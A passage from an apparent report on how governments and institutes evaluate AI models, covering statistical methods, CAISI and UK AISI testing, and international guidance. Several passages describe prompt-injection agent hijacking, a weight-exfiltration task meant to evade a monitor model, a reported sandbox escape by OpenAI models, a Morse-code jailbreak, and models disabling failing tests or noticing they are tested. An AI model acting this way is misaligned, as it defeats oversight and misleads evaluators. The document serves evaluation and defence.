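An evaluator who sees only the two percentages has to treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the gap is then

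√(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/200) ≈ 0.040

or 4 points, as large as the gap itself. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12 points. On this analysis the second model could easily be the better one.

But the two models answered the same questions, and on 176 of them they were both right or both wrong. Those questions don't help to separate the models. A paired analysis gives each question a score of +1 if only the first model was right, −1 if only the second was, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.04, but the standard error falls to

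√((24/200 − 0.04²)/200) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, and the interval shrinks to roughly −1 to +9. The gain comes from removing variation that both models share, much as comparing two steel weights on one balance removes most of the effect of the air.

Even the paired result doesn't quite justify the claim that the first model is better at questions of this type. The first model won 16 of the 24 questions that separate the two, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The evaluator can say that the first model got eight more of these questions right in this run, that the evidence leans towards it being better, and that a gap of more than about nine points is unlikely. If the same proportions held in a larger test, a paired analysis would need about 285 questions to establish a difference at the usual 95% level, and an analysis that treated the two models'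 results as independent would need about 770.

So evaluators should keep the results for each question, and readers should be suspicious of rankings that depend on differences of a few points. Many published leaderboards would look much less decisive if their owners followed this advice.

Pairing is much harder when the test subjects are people, as they are in uplift studies. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign some novices to use a model for a task and others to work without it, then compare how many in each group succeed. NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, addresses this kind of evaluation, one of Keller and colleagues' open questions. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

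Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 22 of another 100 succeed without it. The difference is 8 points, but its standard error is about 6, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to 20 points. The same people can't do the task under both conditions, because someone who has done it once is no longer a novice. Researchers would need around 230 people in each group to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. A study that large would be very expensive in dangerous biology or chemistry, because researchers have to find volunteers and laboratory space. Small studies that find no significant uplift are therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

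### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's own evaluations can show whether it follows this advice. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five subjects and compared the model with several American ones.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
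| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Solve hard science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
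| Three maths contests | Solve advanced school maths problems | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

To combine these scores, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each question as having a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, give or take 28. On a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

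CAISI concluded from the trend in these abilities that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. According to CAISI, the estimates differ because DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model does well, whereas CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

Several parts of this design closely follow the centre's principles. The advance commitment prevents cherry-picking. Two of the benchmarks used non-public data, so the model is unlikely to have trained on the answers. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that it was running the model properly, much as a laboratory checks a balance by weighing a known mass, and got a matching result. It published the settings and computing budgets as well.

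CAISI handled uncertainty less well. It gave margins for the combined ratings but none for the scores on individual benchmarks or for the eight months, the figure most people would remember. It was suitably careful when comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model that scored 749, give or take 46. CAISI called the two models similar instead of declaring DeepSeek the winner.

The more serious problem is validity. A single ability score makes sense if models that are better at one subject are better at the others by a similar amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit that pattern. It was within about three points of GPT-5.5 on each of the maths contests but solved less than half as many hacking puzzles. "Eight months behind" averages the maths and hacking results and doesn't describe either very well. A bank choosing a model and an official worried about cyberattacks would both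 do better to look at the separate scores.

It is also unclear why DeepSeek did worse on CAISI's list. It did badly on both held-out benchmarks, which fits the suspicion that its other scores benefited from familiar questions. But it also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public platform. Perhaps the model is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

CAISI's next reports improved on some of this. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, added standard errors for most individual scores and a confidence band around the trend lines. The error bars still need care, though. GPT-5.5 is listed at "100.0 ± 0.0" on a maths contest with 30 questions. Zero error is fine for accuracy on those 30 questions, if the model always answers them correctly. It is far too confident as an estimate of how the model would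 do on similar questions, because a model with a true success rate of 91% would still get a perfect score on 30 random questions about 6% of the time.

The same report gives an example of an error that averaging doesn't remove. Z.ai supplied a special prompt for maths problems, and CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The standard errors for GLM-5.2 on those contests were around one point, so the choice of prompt moved the result by several times the stated uncertainty, as failing to account for air did in weighing the kilogram. CAISI disclosed this in a note, which is more than most evaluators do, but didn't include it in the error bars.

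Metrologists usually want a second laboratory to repeat an important measurement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did something close to that when it used its own tasks to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 for hacking ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports UK AISI's finding that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed that year. CAISI's estimates, which put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall in June and about four months behind on hacking, also suggest a narrowing gap. The two governments then tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

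A second laboratory is especially valuable because CAISI has a stake in the results. According to the March briefing, its focus areas include tracking competition with China and supporting the spread of American AI abroad. That gives it a reason to prefer a larger gap between American and Chinese models, though its methods make deliberate bias hard to hide. The public record also reveals more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of the most capable American ones. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI could test them without permission, but it tests unreleased American models under agreements that let it share the results confidentially with their developers.

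### Older methods, broader questions

Much of NIST's AI work happens outside the centre, and some of it resembles the speech tests. The AI Technology Evaluation, which another NIST division launched in July 2026, scores models on data that NIST keeps from developers, like the hidden test sets of the common task method. The evaluation begins with models that process pictures as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

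PYMNTS connects the launch to reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hidden test data are a good defence against a model that has memorised the answers, but they do little to contain a model that attacks the computers around it or to reveal one that hides what it can do.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, or ARIA, is a bigger departure. Its staff wanted to know how an application behaves when people use it, so they tested each one at three levels. In model testing, they gave it a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it roughly as they would at home. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal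 effects nobody had anticipated.

The pilot used three harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. An application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal that met dietary needs, or help plan a trip. Plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. An application broke the rules if it revealed a spoiler or refused to share something harmless, so it couldn't score well by refusing everything. Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

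NIST combines all this in what it calls a measurement tree. The individual judgements are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below until a single score from 0 to 10 remains, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples, and the one for the meal planner works out like this:

- In model testing, annotators' answers on five items averaged 6.30.
- In red teaming, annotators' labels came to 3.74 and the testers' own perceptions to 3.05, which average about 3.39.
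- In field testing, the same two sources gave 3.56 and 2.03, which average about 2.80.
- The overall score was 6.30, the highest of the three.

In the other two trees, too, the worst level sets the final score. This is defensible for safety, where a bad result shouldn't disappear into an average. But it means the meal planner's 6.30 came entirely from eight scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The tests in which people used or attacked the application produced lower, less worrying scores, and averaging the three levels would have given about 4.2. Readers can see all this from the tree, but couldn't from the score alone.

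ARIA isn't yet a measurement in the metrologist's sense. Its scores have no stated uncertainty, which NIST says it is still working on. Staff matched questions to concepts after the testing, but construct validity would require doing so beforehand. They also warn that the three applications' scores aren't comparable. Annotators had difficulty judging violations too. In their uncalibrated answers, they found a violation in 185 cases, found none in 445, and couldn't decide in 111.

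Other recent projects leave more of the work to the user. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon framework, an August draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. NIST's online Metrology Center is a catalogue of AI metrics and methods that anyone can submit to, and NIST warns that it hasn't necessarily endorsed or validated the methods listed. This is much less useful to a company than a calibration report, because it leaves the hardest decision, which test to trust, to people who know less about measurement than NIST does. It is consistent, though, with a 2021 statement by NIST staff that they couldn't address every application individually.

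The agency's consortium has also moved towards general measurement. It began as part of the AI Safety Institute. By March 2026 it was called the NIST AI Consortium and had more than 290 member organisations, and staff were planning a "re-envisioned" consortium. NIST has since given it a focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement science and evaluation. The language of measurement hardly changed. Under the 2025 Action Plan, the consortium was to produce "new measurement science" to promote AI's development, nearly the same phrase that a speaker had used at the institute's first workshop. Both administrations accepted measurement, probably because each could use it for its own ends.

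### Tests built for security

The centre's security work has to account for attackers who look for whatever a test missed, a problem that doesn't arise when weighing an object. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them. CAISI built a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendars and files to test for this. According to the March briefing, standard security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. So CAISI also built a system that keeps generating new attacks, retains the best and improves them, which lets staff measure how much effort it takes to break a model.

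None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's system searched for attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. Testing only the public attacks would have made it seem nearly invulnerable.

This work serves a security need, but it still shows NIST's habits. CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best public attack for each model and another to measure that attack, just as NIST separated development and test data in its speech evaluations. When measuring the American models' capabilities, CAISI also switched off some of their safeguards. This made the models less likely to refuse a task, so a low score was better evidence of low ability.

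The tests of GLM-5.2's own safeguards show how much the results depend on the choice of questions. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests. But it worked through ten tasks that involved building real exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, without refusing once when the wording wasn't openly malicious. A tester who used only the first set would have measured the model's reaction to suspicious language and mistaken it for unwillingness to help with an attack.

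DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, was designed around this difficulty. The company Scale AI built it with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025, and the government chose the subject. Its 600 expert-selected questions cover chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

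Scale tested around 30 models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often identified a possible dangerous use for a question and answered it anyway. Refusals were no more common where the risk was high and the benefit low, although researchers had expected them to be. The models' ratings of how serious the questions were also differed considerably from the experts' ratings.

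Scale has kept the data private so that developers can't train on the questions, a precaution NIST neglected in 1987. The choice of chemistry and the attention to refusals as well as right answers come from national security. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the benchmark scores the models' answers, and measuring that uplift would take a trial with novices.

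## Do governments whose AI institutes sit outside metrology also put evaluation first?

The United States runs its AI centre from its national metrology institute, but most other governments with an AI institute put it in a ministry, a research centre or an IT agency. If the US centre emphasises testing because a measurement laboratory hosts it, the other institutes should do less testing, or at least more work of other kinds.

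In 2024, governments whose AI institutes sat outside metrology did not obviously put less emphasis on evaluation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a lot in common. All three were technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Safety evaluations were central to their research, standards work and cooperation with other bodies. But only the American institute belonged to a metrology institute. The British one was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Japanese one was part of an agency that promotes information technology.

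This evidence is weaker than it looks because Araujo and colleagues grouped the three institutes together for their similarities, so their shared central activity isn't very surprising. The institutes were also at different stages. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, while the Japanese institute had ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to draw on tests from abroad.

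Araujo and colleagues also suggest reasons, largely unrelated to metrology, why evaluation appealed to governments. Officials can decide in advance what to do if a model passes or fails a test, and test results give different governments something concrete to discuss. Companies and a few nonprofits had also begun building the field of safety evaluations in late 2022 and early 2023, so governments that wanted to act on AI in 2023 could draw on an existing method and some experts.

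### Britain's institute

Britain is the most useful case because Araujo and colleagues trace the whole model to it. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It presented the taskforce as a way to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI, so testing was not its only purpose at the start. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and remains in the science ministry.

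Burtell and Toner put UK AISI's budget at £100 million a year, but Araujo and colleagues give the same sum as funding until 2030. The institute now reports £66 million per financial year. That is far more than the $10 million proposed for the American institute in 2024, though the gap was smaller than Burtell and Toner's figure implies.

The institute hired from AI companies, universities and the security services. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It lists no metrologist among its leaders. The institute still chose to test models, and did so quickly. In May 2024 it published evaluations of whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge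 of chemistry and biology, or could act on their own in ways people might struggle to control, and of how easily users could get around their safeguards. It also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use.

The institute's choice of tests owes more to safety engineering than to metrology. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff study loss of control with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. For AI, the accident might be a model copying itself across the internet. The model would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make it up), find computers to run on and avoid detection. Staff break these abilities into smaller ones and write tests for each. Their self-replication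 benchmark has 50 tasks. In one, the model must smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

Metrologists begin by defining the quantity they will measure, whereas the British testers begin by imagining an accident and ask which quantities would matter. Both approaches produce a list of things to measure. The British approach gives a clearer reason for each item, but it depends on the testers having imagined the right accidents.

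The institute supplements automated tests with "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work with a model and see how little help it needs to finish a task. It had built more than 80 automated tests for hacking, but staff found that they often missed the upper limit of what a model could do. Expert probing is harder to repeat exactly than a benchmark, and two teams might well get different answers, but that seems acceptable when the question is what a skilled attacker could do.

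The AI Security Institute's work on crime has a more familiar weakness, which is that it measures whether a model will help but not how good the help is. Staff wrote requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and had a language model grade the answers as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledges the limit and planned to compare models' help with what people could find through an internet search.

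### Research on fixing models

The British programme includes a good deal of work on solutions, unlike CAISI's 2025 list of open questions. TechUK (2025), an industry association, lists UK AISI's three priorities as serious risks, better evaluations, and alignment and control. The institute's website gives seven examples of research areas, each with a question. Four are about what AI systems can do or how well current protections work. The other three, on alignment, control and the resilience of society, are at least partly about how to improve something. These examples don't show how much the institute spends on each area.

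The institute's alignment team published a more detailed plan in 2025. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes research on AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control. The team believes no known technical fix would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. It sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Researchers write down the argument they would like to be able to make, look for the steps nobody can yet support, and turn those gaps into problems for specialists in established fields, such as theoretical computer science. Test results can support some steps, but a missing step may instead need a new training method or a mathematical proof.

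Outside researchers do much of this work with grants. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The fund's *Our priority research areas* aims to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try, and to design systems that don't try. The UK government justified the fund by arguing that today's methods of controlling AI will probably be insufficient for more capable systems.

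Only part of the £27 million is British public money. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* lists Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders among the backers. UK AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, and its annual budget is £66 million. If it spent the full £15 million in one year, grants would take a bit under a quarter of the budget, and the true annual share is probably lower.

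The fund also covers measurement. The Alignment Project's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* invites researchers to turn vague alignment problems into tasks they can score. One such problem is how to judge an AI system's work when the people checking it lack the time or expertise. Evaluation therefore overlaps with other safety research, and any estimate of how much an institute spends on each would depend on how one separates them.

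British spending on AI security as a whole is much less focused on testing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced these sums, without giving the period for each:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
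| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |

The last three total £295 million, almost two and a half times the new money for the institute, and pay for protection against attacks, including ones that AI makes easier. Most governments set up their AI institutes to do evaluation, so anyone who looks only at the institutes will overestimate how much governments rely on it.

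### The National Physical Laboratory

Britain's counterpart to NIST is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's national metrology institute. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that such institutes should have a leading role in building confidence in AI. The government nevertheless gave the job of testing frontier models to a new body.

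NPL was given a smaller role than UK AISI, and at a later date. In January 2026, NPL was to set up a Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of public money, according to UKTN's *National Physical Laboratory to establish £10m AI measurement centre* (2026). The government's contract notice on Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, shows that NPL received the work as a direct award, with estimated dates from April 2026 to March 2030. If the £10.5 million covers those four years, the centre has about £2.6 million a year, or 4% of UK AISI's budget.

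The centre works on AI assurance, the checks that help a company or public body decide whether an AI product is fit for use. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises more repeatable and comparable methods, including ways to define what a test measures. In September, with its priorities still unsettled, the centre asked the public for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of October 9. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a test shows how a system did on one set of data, but the buyer may have different data, a different workflow and more or less human supervision.

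NPL is also a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, which works on global AI standards. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that Britain had left standard-setting to this hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute. Britain thus has several bodies doing the work that NIST does in the United States, although the Treasury's new funding for UK AISI also covers technical standards.

Since NPL's centre came more than two years after the AI Safety Institute, it can't be the reason Britain began by testing models. But its plans look a lot like CAISI's 2025 agenda. Staff at both want to define what a test measures and find out how far the result applies to real use. UK AISI's researchers also care about these problems and have a "science of evaluations" team, but they organise most of their agenda around particular dangers. So even if a government doesn't need a measurement laboratory to take an interest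 in testing, having one may affect which questions about testing it takes up first.

### France's four-member institute

France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, could plausibly have run the country's AI institute alone, as NIST did in the United States. It had worked on AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics, according to LNE (2025). But when the government opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025, it made LNE one of four members, alongside ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; and PEReN, a government team with expertise in digital regulation.

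Indiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, leads INESIA together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. France is therefore a halfway case, since LNE's metrologists take part but security and industry officials are in charge.

If an institute's host determined its work, INESIA should focus on measurement less than the American centre does and more than the British one does. Its three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation. Only evaluation is clearly within LNE's field, though tests would help with the other two missions. LNE gives no budget for INESIA and doesn't explain how the four members divide the work, so we can't tell whether evaluation takes a third of the effort or nearly all of it. LNE also has an obvious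 interest in presenting itself as important to the new institute.

In a series of posts by national institutes, INESIA advises other evaluators on what to do when money, time and expertise are short. According to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it recommends first asking who will use the result and which findings would change that person's next step. Evaluators should then run quick, light tests and investigate further only if those find something. This advice is sensible, and it is a small clue that INESIA's approach is closer to a ministerial adviser's than to a calibration laboratory's.

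### Five other institutes

There is less evidence on the remaining institutes. Much of the table below is based on a 2024 account by Araujo and colleagues, supplemented by later outputs where they are recorded. "Unclear" marks gaps in the evidence.

| Jurisdiction | Host body | Link to metrology | Main outputs | Safety research beyond evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None through the host, but guidelines match NIST's risk framework | Business guidelines and work on evaluation methods | None planned in 2024 |
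| Canada | Federal industry department | A research partner, the National Research Council, is the national metrology institute | Advice on what evaluators should disclose | Yes, helps to fund the Alignment Project |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre | Unclear | Advice on testing whole AI systems | Research was its main activity in 2024, but the content is unclear |
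| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | None through the host | Regulation, codes of practice and evaluations | Unclear |

Canada doesn't fit a simple comparison because its institute is outside a metrology laboratory but works with one, and it also helps fund alignment research. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), treats good reporting as a condition for sound decisions and proper oversight. It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details that could help an attacker, such as the questions in a test about chemical weapons.

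The EU is the only case in the table where the host can enforce rules. Araujo and colleagues list eight kinds of obligation that the EU's AI Act places on companies that offer general-purpose models. Model evaluation is one, and others include reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft or attack. The AI Office has less reason to treat a test as the end product, because it can require a company to act on the result.

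This suggests that an institute's legal powers might explain its emphasis on evaluation better than whether a metrology agency hosts it. A body that can't issue binding orders can still run tests and publish advice. But the EU is only one case, and its code of practice also addresses measurement quality by requiring companies' evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

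### Why the network changed its name

On November 21, 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its mission statement (2024) presents its members as technical organisations that will advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions to them.

A year later the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust, which the government considers vital to AI adoption.

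That explains why the members wanted "measurement" in the name, but not why they removed "safety". The trade publication MLex put the removal in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). No official seems to have given a reason. The most likely explanation is that the word no longer suited several important members. Britain had replaced it with "security" in February 2025, the United States had dropped it in June, and France had opened an institute for "evaluation and security". All ten members could still support measurement, whether they cared more about catastrophe or about sales. Alternatively, the members may simply have considered poor methods their most pressing shared problem, since the San Diego meeting consisted largely of technical workshops.

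Britain's AI institute is not part of a metrology agency, but Britain helped lead the network towards the language of measurement. It was also expanding its own research on solutions at the time, so the network's name does not reliably indicate what each member does at home.

In February 2026 the members published a list of points on which they agreed. Most are familiar from NIST's guidance, such as setting clear objectives and stating uncertainty. More notably, the list calls for testing models in different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in English may fail elsewhere. The members left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, some participants pointed out that evaluators don't always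 set out to measure risk. That is true of many benchmarks, but it is striking that the members left the question open, since their group began as a network of safety institutes.

### What the network recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside organisations that test language models with existing, automatically scored benchmarks. It explicitly builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and also starts with the purpose of the test. It tells evaluators to examine individual questions and to avoid benchmarks on which all the best models already score highly.

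Much of the practical advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators may try different prompts and settings. But tuning these on the questions that produce the final score is a form of training on the test, as in the 1987 speech tests. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups:

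1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for seeing how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators leave alone until the final run.

Splitting the questions makes the final score fairer but less precise, because fewer questions count toward it. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the score might come from only 50. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error would then be about 5.7 percentage points, twice the 2.8 for the full 200. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big tuning set.

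Evaluators also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20% of tries. If testers let it try ten times and count any success, it passes about 89% of the time, provided the tries are independent. The 89% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the 20% figure is relevant to a company that needs the job done properly the first time. The network advises evaluators to pick the method that matches what they want to measure and to report which one they used. It suggests worst-case figures for risk assessments, where an average might hide the danger.

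Evaluators should then check whether the test worked. They should keep full records and read some of them, because a model may score well by searching for the answers online or by switching off a software test it was failing. When a language model grades the results, people should also grade a sample and compare. Evaluators should also record whether the developer's safeguards were on and report any sign that the model detected it was being tested.

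The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can distort what evaluators study. Once they decide to use automated scoring, they tend to choose things that are easy to score that way, even if they really care about something else. The scope of the network's own document arguably shows this, since it leaves out studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things, tests by human experts, and tests of how a model tends to behave, all of which matter for safety. The network's members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first, and the members may cover the other kinds later.

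In the result, the principles for designing a test come mostly from NIST, and the three-way split comes from UK AISI's own elicitation protocol. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also credits Australia's institute with a contribution, and the members refer readers to Singapore's testing guide. An evaluator in a country with no link to a metrology institute can now learn NIST's methods from this document.

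### How far the comparison goes

That borrowing makes other countries a weaker test of NIST's influence. By 2024, Japan had already matched its business guidelines to NIST's risk framework. Influence also ran in the other direction. Britain announced its taskforce six months before the American institute existed, and the two governments launched their institutes in the same week, at a summit in Britain. Both hired researchers who had worked at OpenAI. If ten members of a network put evaluation first after copying one another and hiring from the same small field, they count as far fewer than ten independent cases, perhaps only one or two.

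Only one AI institute, the American centre at NIST, is clearly part of a national metrology institute. It differs from the British institute in budget, staff and politics as well as in its host. Britain's larger programme of alignment research might therefore reflect its independence from a measurement laboratory, or just a budget several times as large. The American institute also planned safety research in 2024, when it was already part of NIST.

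The evidence on what each institute does is also uneven. It comes mainly from mission statements, websites and published guidance, which show what an institute wants to be known for. These sources leave out secret work, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. They also don't provide enough information to compare how many people in each country work on tests and how many work on solutions.

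China, which is outside the network and has very different politics, is probably the most independent case of a government turning to AI testing, and it too did so through a standards body. Araujo and colleagues describe guidance from TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, on how companies should test the output of generative AI. The risks to test for include ethnic discrimination and leaks of trade secrets, which other governments would recognise, and also incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The committee told companies to pay attention to long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but required no specific measures against them.

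## Can measurement science tell whether an AI system is safe?

Governments as different as Britain's and China's have turned to AI testing, possibly because testing suits the problem. If measurement science is a good way to find out whether an AI system is safe, officials could have chosen it on its merits, and NIST's history would explain less of their choice. Otherwise, there must be another reason for its popularity.

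### What better measurement would allow

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, makes the case for measurement. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and several government institutes, met in April 2025 to discuss a draft. In a short section on metrology, the contributors write that current ways of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expect better metrology to make comparisons between systems more reliable, thresholds more precise and large safety margins less necessary.

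A threshold here is a measured level of risk or ability at which a developer or government has agreed to act. Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If a score can be wrong by 10 points in either direction, a cautious regulator has to require safeguards for scores of 40% and above. If testers reduce the uncertainty to 2 points, the regulator can start at 48%. A developer whose model scores 44% then avoids unnecessary safeguards, and the public has the same protection. This precision already matters because companies' own policies and the EU's rules tie decisions about releasing models to risk assessments.

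The argument works only if those two points cover everything that could make the score wrong, including a badly chosen test. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It mentions an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

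### Does safety have a unit?

The harm an AI system does depends on who uses it and how often, unlike the mass of a steel weight, which is the same whoever owns it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard replies 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is only illustrative, but it shows that "which model is safer?" can refer to at least two things: the risk in each conversation and the harm across a population. A metrologist would want to choose one before measuring anything.

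*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes dividing the measurement of AI systems between two older traditions. Physical metrology would cover the hardware, where instruments can measure power, time and temperature directly and the results can be traced to international units. Psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, would cover behaviour, where researchers must infer a hidden property such as deceptiveness from many answers. Two layers sit between the hardware and the behaviour, one for the operating software and one for the model's internal numbers. Researchers can read those numbers exactly but often can't interpret them.

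Under the proposal, researchers would also work out what type of scale each property belongs on, because the scale type determines which statements about the numbers make sense.

| Type of scale | AI example | What the values support |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The kind of architecture a model has | Sorting models into groups |
| Ordinal | A place on a leaderboard | Ranking, but not how far apart two models are |
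| Interval | An ability score from item response theory | Comparing gaps, but not ratios |
| Ratio | Electricity used in training | Comparing gaps and ratios |

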